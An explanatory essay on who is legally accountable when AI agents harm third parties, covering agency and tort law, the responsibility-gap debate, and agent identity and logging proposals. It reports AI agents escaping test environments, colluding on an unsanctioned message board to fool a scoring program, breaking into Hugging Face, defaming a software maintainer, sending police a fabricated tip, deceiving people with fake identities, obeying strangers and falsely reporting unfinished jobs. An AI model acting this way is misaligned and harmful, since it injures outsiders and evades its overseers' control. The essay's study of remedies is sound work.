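# Who Answers for Harm an AI Agent Does to Third Parties

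## What is the accountability gap?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions, such as sending messages or making purchases, with little or no human approval of each step. Firms and individuals use agents to book travel, answer customers, write code and negotiate with suppliers, and some of the people those agents deal with never agreed to deal with a machine. An accountability gap exists when one of those people suffers a wrongful harm and cannot make any person or firm answer for it. A sawmill that loses a customer because the customer's agent found cheaper oak has not been wronged, so its loss is not part of the gap.

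Legal scholars define AI agents in similar ways. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2025), for example, defines them as systems that can plan and carry out complex tasks with only limited human involvement. A chatbot can suggest an itinerary, but an agent can also book and pay for it. Web crawlers and automated trading systems also act unsupervised, but within limits fixed by programmers. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl 2026) points out that an agent driven by a language model has no fixed list of possible actions. People want agents for this flexibility, but it also means nobody can list their possible mistakes in advance.

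### The agency triangle and the parties it leaves out

The word "agent" was a legal term long before it was a computing term. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. The agent's dealings with a third party can bind the principal and the third party to each other. For example, when an estate agent sells a house, the contract is between the seller and the buyer. Agency law also protects third parties, such as the buyer. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous submission to the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, describes this protection as a major and often overlooked goal of agency law.

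An AI agent is not an agent in this sense because it lacks legal personality, the capacity to own property, owe duties, sue and be sued in one's own name. It cannot consent to act for anyone, and it has no savings or reputation to lose. Desai and Riedl would therefore use agency law only by analogy. In that analogy, the principal is the person or firm on whose behalf the software acts. A third party is anyone else the software deals with or affects, including trading partners and bystanders but not the software's makers.

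The triangle also leaves out some of the parties involved. When a shop uses a purchasing agent, one firm may have trained the model and another may have built the software around it, adding its own tools and hidden instructions. Both firms are developers. The shop that puts the agent to work is the deployer, who is usually the principal and sometimes also the developer. The agent trades on a platform that someone else owns, where it encounters other firms' agents. *Agents Aren't Agents* describes how trainers, hosts, software makers and users all steer the same system, so no one of them gives it all its instructions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) adds that when agents trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers in ways that are hard to untangle.

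### Three permissions

In an invented example, Maria, a furniture maker, tells an agent to buy oak for up to £2,000. The agent finds Owen, a sawmill owner, on an online timber market and exchanges messages with him. Maria can permit the purchase, Owen can consent to deal with her agent, and the company that runs the market can permit the agent to enter its system, but none of these permissions replaces another.

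When Maria clicks "allow", she gives only her own permission, and it is easy to forget that her agent may also need permission from the seller and the market. Suppose the agent orders £1,500 of oak from Owen, who knows he is trading with software and does not mind, but the market's terms ban automated accounts. Maria and Owen have both agreed, but the agent had no permission to use the market. If the market's terms allowed agents but the agent ordered £9,000 of oak, it would have gone over budget without Maria's permission. If the order were within budget and the terms allowed agents, but Owen sold only to people and thought he was writing to one, his consent would be in doubt, however careful Maria had been.

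Ruth owns a rival mill. While comparing suppliers, Maria's agent falsely posts on the market that Ruth's oak has beetle in it, and two of her customers cancel their orders. Nobody asked Ruth for permission to do anything. People who need a remedy are often, like Ruth, not the ones who gave the agent permission to act. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives everyday examples, such as a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel or a workplace agent that edits a record colleagues share.

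### Contract, tort and the stranger

Ruth's first difficulty is that she has no contract. The parties to a contract choose their duties and owe them mainly to each other. Maria's terms with the software maker may say who pays when the agent makes a mistake, and may cap the amount. If the order binds Maria, Owen can hold her to the price. English and American law let outsiders enforce some contracts made for their benefit, but few firms write software licences to benefit outsiders like Ruth.

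Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, imposes duties on people whether or not they chose them. A motorist owes care to a cyclist she has never met. Likewise, Ruth can complain of a damaging falsehood without having signed anything. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) explains that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce relies on this contrast between imposed and chosen duties in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, an expert statement of July 2026 that does not bind the courts. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* notes that where there is no contract, negligence often determines who bears an unintended loss. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care towards someone who was owed that care.

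However, tort law gives strangers weaker protection against pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's body or property. Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts* reports that English negligence law generally requires a "special relationship" between the parties before it compensates such a loss. This is a problem for victims of AI agents, since software that sends messages and places orders will more often cause financial loss than physical injury.

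### What a victim has to be able to answer

Someone in Ruth's position may have to answer five questions, and the accountability gap can arise from any of them. Whose agent was it? Was the act authorised? Was anyone at fault? What caused the harm? Can anyone pay?

Before someone harmed by an AI agent can argue about who is legally responsible, they have to find out whose agent it was. Ruth sees a message from an account with a made-up name. She needs to know who is behind it before she can argue for attribution, which means treating what a system did as the act of a particular person or firm. Some agents may have no human operator to identify. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises this concern and suggests holding to account the AI itself or an associated entity, such as an owner, "if one can be found".

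Authority matters most to people who made a deal. Actual authority is the power to act that a principal has expressly or implicitly given an agent. Apparent authority is the power an agent seems to have because of something the principal said or did, on which a third party reasonably relied. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), principals who want to escape a bargain usually argue that no agency existed or that the agent exceeded its authority. So if Maria's agent overspends, what Maria said, and to whom, matters to Owen. Authority is a poor test for Ruth's claim. Maria never authorised a lie about beetles, but it would be odd if that alone decided whether Ruth gets paid.

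Much of the legal argument is about fault. Maria may have been careless in not reading what her agent was posting, or the developer may have tested it badly. If both took reasonable care, Ruth has no negligence claim against either. Two other doctrines could still make someone liable. Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong committed by someone else, as when an employer pays for an employee's wrong, though scholars disagree about whether software can be treated like an employee for this purpose. Strict liability does not depend on carelessness or intent.

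Even a careless defendant pays only for harm that the carelessness caused. The false message might have come from the model, the software maker's hidden instructions, Maria's prompt, or another agent's message that Maria's agent repeated. *Agents Aren't Agents* observes that, without internal logs, an outsider cannot tell poor testing from a risk that a firm knowingly took. If Ruth can show that several firms are liable, she may not have to divide the blame among them. Where joint and several liability applies, she can collect her whole loss from any one of them, and the firms settle the shares among themselves.

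And then somebody needs money. Ruth may win against a furniture maker with no insurance and an overdraft. The agent owns nothing.

Some writers define the gap more narrowly than this. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, warns of "liability gaps". As quoted in Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood* (2025), it defines these as cases where no natural or legal person is liable. In *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, Waltermann (2021) likewise means harm that the victim should not have to bear but for which current law holds no one responsible. In her example from German contract law, the customer bears the loss if a software agent causes a breach and its operator can show that it broke no obligation of its own. These definitions cover gaps in the rules. They leave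 out cases where the owner cannot be identified or cannot pay, which leave the victim just as badly off and which a new rule about fault would not fix.

### Does autonomy itself create a gap?

The philosophical argument for a gap is older than today's agents. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), reasoned as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives.
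2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from manufacturer to operator. The operator answers for a machine that works as specified, the manufacturer for one that does not.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while in use, so neither of them can predict what it will do in a given case.
4. Often nobody can supervise it either, because it works too fast or has information that the operator lacks.
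5. Society will not give such machines up.

It follows, for Matthias, that there is a growing class of machine actions for which nobody has enough control to bear responsibility justly.

Matthias gives the example of a candle: you are at fault if you burn your house down with it, but the maker is at fault if it explodes. He contrasts this with a lift that learns traffic patterns by trial and error. Although nobody pressed a wrong button, the lift strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Matthias argues that the lift was not defective, because a system that learns by trial and error must sometimes make mistakes. He also imagines a robot dog that teaches itself to gallop to save its battery and knocks over a child.

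Step 3 needs some adjustment for current agents. Many run on models whose internal settings stay fixed during use, so they do not learn quite as the lift does. They are still unpredictable, because their outputs are partly random and they encounter instructions and web pages that no tester saw. The conclusion could therefore still hold. A more serious weakness is in a footnote, where Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning. If so, a person did control the decision to release the machine.

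Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, base their reply on this sort of earlier decision. On the classical view, they say, a person is morally responsible for an outcome if they helped cause it, made a considered decision, and had the relevant knowledge. Matthias adds a fourth condition, control over events once they are under way. Their counterexample to this condition is a driver who knows he has epilepsy, drives anyway, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. He has no control at the moment of the crash, but he is still responsible because he knew the risk and took it. The same goes for someone who sets a self-driving car going. She cannot know which accident will happen, but she knows, or ought to know, what kinds can happen.

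The reply successfully rebuts the claim that lost control always means lost responsibility, but it claims little more than that. It concedes that a gap may remain where the consequences are unforeseeable. Whether a consequence counts as foreseeable depends on how broadly one describes it. Anyone who reads the news can foresee that an agent may do some damage online, but not that it will invent a beetle infestation at Ruth's mill. Every harm is foreseeable if described broadly enough, so the gap appears only when harms are described more narrowly.

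English lawyers have reached a similar conclusion. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting of the taskforce's statement, told an audience that "in the real world there's a user", the Law Gazette reported. Someone decided to deploy the AI, he said, and in most real cases that decision is the cause of the harm. Asked about liability gaps, he named harm that follows from a reasonable deployment and the difficulty of proving causation, though he thought the latter was more theoretical than real.

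Lauwaert and Oimann also distinguish a true gap from the "problem of many hands". When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, many people were at fault, but it was hard to say who was responsible for what. Harm by AI agents will often be a problem of many hands rather than a true gap.

### Blame, liability and regulation

Matthias treated moral and legal responsibility together, while Lauwaert and Oimann set the law aside. A person is morally responsible when others may rightly blame or praise her. Legal liability is an obligation that a court can enforce, usually by ordering payment, and it does not always require blame. For example, an employer who did everything right may still have to pay for harm caused by a careless driver who works for him. The difference matters to a victim because even if Matthias is right that nobody deserves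 blame for the galloping dog, a legislature could make the manufacturer pay for the child's treatment. Matthias himself mentions insurance and taxation as ways to spread the cost of accidents that are no one's fault.

The moral debate can also be too reassuring. Lauwaert and Oimann argue that a gap need not be a disaster. They say engineers can repair the system to prevent a repeat, and a community can honour a victim without punishing anyone, for instance at a funeral, but neither response would get Ruth her orders back.

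Regulatory accountability means answering to a public authority that can demand explanations, order changes or impose fines. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) covers both the taskforce's work on private claims and a separate British debate about how financial regulators should supervise firms whose systems increasingly act on their own. A regulator may be able to act against a firm that no victim could afford to sue, but a fine normally goes to the state. A firm can also satisfy its regulator and still owe damages.

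In each of these forms of accountability, there is somebody to answer to. Shi and DiFranzo, borrowing from the political scientist Mark Bovens, describe accountability as answering to a forum that can question, judge and require correction. A log of what the agent did can give such a forum evidence but can't replace it. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agent systems and found monitoring records clearly visible in 37, but a way for an affected person to challenge what the agent had done clearly visible in only one. They picked the sample for its technical detail and could see only what developers publish, so the count does not show how many working systems lack a complaints route. It does suggest that the people who describe these systems have written little about how someone like Ruth could challenge what an agent did.

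## What harm have AI agents done to third parties?

A case similar to Ruth's happened in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the Python programming language. An account called crabby-rathbun submitted a request to make a small change that would speed up the project's code. Willison's short notice about the incident, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), takes its title from Shambaugh's own blog posts. It reports that the change was clearly the work of an AI, that Shambaugh closed the request, and that the account replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

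In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gives ordinary reasons for rejecting the agent's code. Matplotlib requires human involvement in new code, and he had reserved this task for beginners who wanted an easy first contribution. He spent longer writing up the task than it would have taken him to make the change himself. The maintainers later concluded that the change wasn't worth making.

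The attack on Shambaugh ran to about 1,100 words and included invented facts. About a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where people had followed a link straight to its post. The news site Ars Technica then published an article about the incident with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site took the article down and admitted the fabrication.

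The operator of the agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, came forward anonymously six days after the attack. In an account that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator called the agent "a kind of social experiment". Its job was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them, submit the fixes and blog about the work. The operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. The operator supervised it with replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published.

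The agent's standing instructions described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't stand down", but they also included a rule against being an asshole. They did not include any instruction to attack anyone. The agent could edit these instructions, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. He bases this partly on the pace of the work, which continued for 59 hours without a break. Shambaugh was the victim and made these estimates without the agent's logs, and the operator had strong reason to play down their own part.

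Shambaugh got very little remedy. The agent posted an apology but left the attack online. The operator gave an apology that Shambaugh considered half-hearted, and the agent went quiet after he asked for it to stop. He had found clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself because he did not want to start a witch hunt.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's experimental agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had both developed and deployed the agents; no customer had set them to work. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published on 26 August alongside a longer technical report, gives the company's account.

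OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. An agent passes a task by breaking into a practice target and retrieving a hidden piece of text called the "flag". Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it also sold to the public. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on both so that the test would show their full abilities. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks may have had no solution. Agents stuck on those 198 tasks did most of the damage.

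On 8 July agents left their test environment and reached the public internet. Two days later one of them found login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and shared them with other agents. According to OpenAI, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 data-processing servers in Hugging Face's live system, collected credentials for its cloud accounts and internal messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took private files related to security tests and copied some private data into a public dataset.

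*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents also reached five datasets belonging to Hugging Face's customers. Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 agent actions and found no unauthorised change in any software it had shipped, though Dubach cautions that this does not rule out other access. The agents also took over a program that a customer was running at Modal, a cloud computing company, and stored files for the attack in an account at another company, which OpenAI does not name.

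The best figures for the number of agents come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, all supposed to work in isolation. Roughly 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Judging by their written reasoning, they mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the program did not make the check they were trying to get round, so the intrusion could not have raised their scores.

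One agent described the activity in its reasoning as an attack on a third party and added, "This is arguably unauthorized." If a human employee had written that line in a diary, it would be strong evidence of knowledge.

The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. There was so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable". Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, adds that the extent of the break-in and the quality of OpenAI's response were outside their remit. The investigators therefore checked how the agents behind the break-in behaved, but the list of what those agents took comes from the two companies' own accounts. For the first month, most of that information came from the victim, Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) contrasts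 the two companies' disclosures in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, as well as internet access that the rules did not allow. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, the day before the agents got out. It now concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

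Hugging Face detected the break-in first. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company blamed an autonomous system of AI agents but could not say whose model was running it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July an alert about odd activity inside OpenAI's systems started a new investigation. The next day the investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in, and that OpenAI's systems appeared in its records of the attack. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, ten days after its agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

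According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, OpenAI claimed that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack. OpenAI's technical report says the company's own alert came first. The difference may matter in court, but in both accounts OpenAI needed the victim's records to recognise the break-in as its own.

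Hugging Face closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials, hired forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. Its chief executive later said that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI locked away the research model and stopped training it. Its plan to prevent a repeat covers security, monitoring, alignment and incident response. California's lawsuit asks the court to order changes and to make OpenAI give up profits, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

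### A false tip and other tests that reached outsiders

An agent can cause trouble for outsiders without breaking into anything. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was again both the developer and the deployer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's report at length.

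In an automated exercise, Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carried them out. One page was about a murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page gave no description of the killer. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit filling in forms.

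According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the model sent the tip on 18 July. Police safeguards flagged it as spam, so no detective spent time on it and nobody came under suspicion for matching a description. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic shut down the exercise and cut off internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

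The same disclosure covered other unwanted actions, which Anthropic said had "minimal real-world impact". *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models had also filed visa forms. The White House was among the organisations affected, and its new Super Intelligence Force responded the same day. According to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), the force told AI firms to report such incidents and fix any harm.

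Anthropic's models have broken into other organisations' systems too. After the Hugging Face news, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its own security tests (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*) and found three cases in which a model had got into an outside organisation's systems. It notified the organisations on 27 July. It reached two of the three, and neither had noticed the intrusion, so they wouldn't have known to seek a remedy if Anthropic hadn't told them. A fourth case, from January, came to light only in August, after a search of roughly 481 million transcripts (The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*).

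The deployer can also be a public body. Liu and Gold report in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* that an Anthropic model used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code while the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was running it with weakened safeguards.

### Agents that obey strangers

In all these cases, the agent belonged to the person who started it, and no outsider gave it orders. *Agents of Chaos*, published in February 2026, tested what happens when outsiders do. The researchers set up six agents on OpenClaw, the same free software that MJ Rathbun ran on. Four used Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights anyone can download, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, an email account, its own isolated virtual computer and access to a chat server, and could run commands and rewrite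 its own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

The eleven main case studies include agents that followed instructions from people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and were fooled by impersonators. Some spread damaging claims about people to other agents. One disabled its own email program to keep a secret, without any reliable check that the secret had been deleted. Several reported finishing jobs they had not finished.

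This gives someone in Ruth's position another suspect, because the person who steered the agent may be neither its owner nor its developer, and may have done it with a few chat messages.

The study was a search for weaknesses, and one example proves that a weakness exists, so the eleven cases do not show how often an ordinary agent would obey a stranger. Some attacks failed, and one agent refused to help forge an email. Humans started most of the agents' actions. Even an agent told to act on its own usually went back to its owner for instructions, partly because the scheduling features kept breaking. MJ Rathbun's operator, however, had told it to set itself reminders for almost everything, which is the kind of explicit instruction the laboratory agents needed before they would work unattended. Their reliance on humans therefore does not necessarily count against Shambaugh's view that MJ Rathbun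 acted alone.

### How common is this?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often AI agents harm third parties. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But calculating a rate also requires the total number of tasks agents carried out, and many of these incidents may not have hurt an outsider. Anthropic's first review found three break-ins in about 141,000 runs, or roughly one in 47,000. Those runs were security tests in which the models had been asked to hack something, however, so the rate is almost no guide to how often an agent doing an ordinary task, such as buying oak, would cause harm.

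The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that its agents also attacked public information websites and foreign government databases of health records. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit that is only weeks old. Boone reports that OpenAI's spokesman responded that the state was singling the company out over a problem every major laboratory has identified.

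Tests could overstate or understate the harm agents do in ordinary use. Developers often switch off safeguards for tests, which makes bad behaviour more likely than in a product on sale. They also keep transcripts, which makes bad behaviour easier to find. Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of records for its fourth case. Nobody could have done the same for MJ Rathbun, whose records were scattered across several providers. Shambaugh knew about the attack only because the agent sent him the link.

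## Can the injured party find out whose agent it was?

Shambaugh had a link to the attack on him but did not know whose agent had made it. He could not have sued an account called crabby-rathbun, because a court needs a person or company that it can summon and, if the claim succeeds, order to pay.

Courts can sometimes help a victim find that person or company. Since the Norwich Pharmacal decision of the 1970s, English courts have been able to order someone who was innocently mixed up in a wrong to reveal who committed it. In the United States, a claimant can often sue a "John Doe" and then subpoena a website for the user's details. But a website can hand over only what it has, which may be an email address and an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that IP addresses can change and that several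 people can share one.

### Where the trail breaks

Suppose Maria's agent handed the job of comparing sawmills to a second agent, run by another company. The second agent posted the beetle message on the timber market under a made-up name, and Ruth can see only that post.

The market's records might lead her to the company that runs the second agent, if whoever opened the account gave real details, but they are less likely to lead her to Maria. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of technical standards, found no production-ready standard that traces authority back through a chain of agents to the human who started it, in a way that every service along the chain can check. This is partly because agents use tools designed for people. OAuth, for example, lets a calendar app read someone's airline bookings without learning their password. An agent that uses OAuth unmodified may replay its user's digital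 pass, or "token", so the service cannot tell the agent from the user.

If Maria had downloaded a model's weights and run the agent on her own computer, no AI company would have an account in her name or a copy of the session.

A victim who learns whose agent it was may still lack evidence. Maria's instructions, her agent's plan and its message to the second agent are stored on computers controlled by the likely defendants, Maria and the two companies. Hugging Face had traces of the break-in on its own servers and still could not at first identify the culprit. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets a court order a defendant to disclose evidence, but only once the defendant has been identified.

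### Labels and identifiers

The simplest remedy is a label. Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Ruth would learn from a label that software wrote the post about her oak, but not whose software it was. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) observes that such a label also does not identify the particular system. Merely reading a public post may not count as direct interaction, in which case Article 50(1) would not require a label.

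Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose an ID for each "instance" of an AI system, which roughly means one user's session with it. The ID contains a unique identifier and attributes, which can include the system's documentation, a record of earlier incidents, and links to the agent that created the instance and to any agents the instance created. They compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which lets people look up the history of that particular plane.

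The paper uses an invented case to show how the links would work. A user sets an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent creates sub-agents, some of them perhaps run by other companies. Each sub-agent gives its ID to a telephone service, which stores it with the record of the call. When victims complain, the telephone company alerts the police, who approach the companies running the sub-agents, with a warrant if necessary. The police can then follow the links from each sub-agent to the original agent and on to the user. The paper acknowledges that the benefit may be modest, since the police could probably trace IP addresses instead and IDs might only save time.

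In Ruth's case, the market would store the second agent's ID with the post, and a link in that ID would point to Maria's agent. But Ruth would depend on the market to give her the ID. The police are unlikely to investigate a false remark about beetles, so she would have to persuade the market and both companies to help her, or get a court to make them.

The scheme also has to withstand forgery. Encrypted connections prevent someone from altering an ID on its way to the market, and digital signatures prevent someone from inventing an ID and attributing it to a reputable company. Someone could also attach a genuine ID to a different agent. To prevent this, the paper suggests adapting an existing standard that binds information about origin to a particular piece of content.

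### From an identifier to a person

Like a car's number plate, an identifier alone does not contain a name. In the 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues call the missing step "identity binding", which means verifying who a person or company is and linking that identity to the agent. The name need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold Maria's details and release them only when needed, for instance to bring a lawsuit.

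Ruth could then take the identifier she got from the market to the intermediary. The paper leaves open who may ask for a name and on what conditions. That is the most important detail for her, because she is no better off if only the police and regulators may ask.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, would have the agent carry proof of whom it works for. They build on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that lets people sign in to one service with an account from another. For Maria it would work like this:

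1. She signs in with an identity provider, such as Google, and receives a token that says who she is.
2. She registers her agent with the provider. A second token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits. The AI company could do this automatically when she creates the agent.
3. She signs a delegation token that refers to the other two. It states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and how a service can check whether she has withdrawn it.
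4. The agent presents these credentials to the market, which verifies them before giving it access.

If Maria's agent had posted the message directly, the market would now have signed evidence connecting it to her. The second agent makes that connection harder to establish. South and colleagues suggest that an agent receiving a task should restate its limits in a structured form, which is logged and approved by the first agent or the user. That would preserve the connection, but only if both companies adopt compatible systems.

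### What the logs would show

Even if credentials lead Ruth to Maria, Ruth may still be unable to show how the lie arose. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, treats the interaction log as the main evidence in such cases. A useful log would record Maria's instruction, the steps her agent divided it into, the tools it used and the results they returned. A court could then look for where the agent departed from that instruction. If the beetle claim first appears in the second agent's output, Ruth should look at that agent's operator. If Maria's agent supplied the claim, the second agent only repeated it.

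Yao proposes a standard of care for developers that includes "forensic logging", but existing duties are narrower. The EU AI Act's logging rules, for example, apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used to screen job applicants. An agent that buys oak would not normally be one of them.

Who keeps the log matters too. South and colleagues would let the delegation token carry a logging address, so that the market could record what the agent did. Ruth would then have a record that neither Maria nor her software supplier had written, but it would cover only the agent's dealings with the market, and the lie may have started earlier.

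### Do today's agents identify themselves?

Most AI agents do not identify themselves as AI by default, as far as their developers' documents show. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with AI. The business platforms generally left disclosure to their customers.

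Websites are not much better than people at identifying agents. Only seven agents had both a stable, published "user-agent string", the text that identifies software to a website, and published IP addresses to check it against. Six agents used strings resembling Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses, which made their traffic look human. One product, Browser Use, was advertised as having an agent that browses "like a human".

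ChatGPT Agent was the only one that cryptographically signed its requests. A website can check the signature against a public key to confirm that the request came from ChatGPT Agent. If Maria had used it, the market could have traced the request to OpenAI, but would have needed OpenAI's records to identify her.

The researchers read documents, tried some demos and wrote to the developers, but did not test how the agents behaved. Some of the 21 may therefore disclose more in practice than the documents show. Only four developers sent substantive comments. The cut-off also came before OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun, attracted wide attention. An index of finished commercial products probably overstates disclosure across the field, since a hobbyist who assembles an agent at home publishes no documentation.

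### Where the standards stand

NIST, the US standards institute, opened its work on agent identity in February 2026 with a draft concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing that describes a demonstration project as "planned". NIST's project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), still invites comments and calls the project "potential". In October NIST published a blog post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

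Even a finished project might not help Ruth much. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the proposed demonstration concerns agents in enterprise settings. Knowing which agents a company's own staff are running is a different problem from the one Ruth faces as a sawmill owner dealing with a stranger's agent.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is also working on agent identity. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that participants at its recent San Francisco meeting discussed whether an OAuth identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. Ruth needs to identify the running copy, because thousands of customers may use the same software. The meeting also included a session on tracing delegation between agents.

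The FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, and GLEIF, which oversees identity codes for companies, have also started work on identifying agents, according to McConvey's *Agents are going rogue* (2026). In August, the US intelligence official Doug Cossa said the government has no unified system across its agencies for identifying AI agents, PYMNTS reports in *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

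### Privacy, evasion and the wrong suspect

An agent's records can reveal more about its user than a browsing history. Flanagan imagines someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Anyone who could connect that agent's dealings across several websites would learn all this. South and colleagues concede that identity providers could track agents across services. Chan, Wei and colleagues add that weaker anonymity could expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers. They conclude that identity binding will not suit every use.

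There are decent technical ways to protect privacy. An agent can use a different pseudonym with each service, or a credential that proves one fact, such as permission to spend £2,000, without revealing the rest. The trusted intermediary seems to suit victims best, because Ruth doesn't need Maria's name until something goes wrong. But the intermediary has to be competent. Chan, Wei and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites certified by TRUSTe were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

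Bad actors will also try to avoid identification. They can run their own agents, choose companies that issue no IDs, or borrow someone else's ID. Chan and colleagues suggest in *IDs for AI Systems* that services could demand an ID or limit what an agent can do without one. They point to HTTPS, the protocol for secure web connections, which became normal partly because browsers warned people about sites that lacked it. They would apply these restrictions first to large payments and contact with humans, and would still let agents without IDs use services.

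That reply works better for careless owners than for criminals. Maria has no reason to hide, and would probably accept an ID that came with the product. But an agent may also evade identification without its owner telling it to. OpenAI's agents used other people's login credentials at Hugging Face, and an agent that does this presents a false identity even if its maker gave it an ID.

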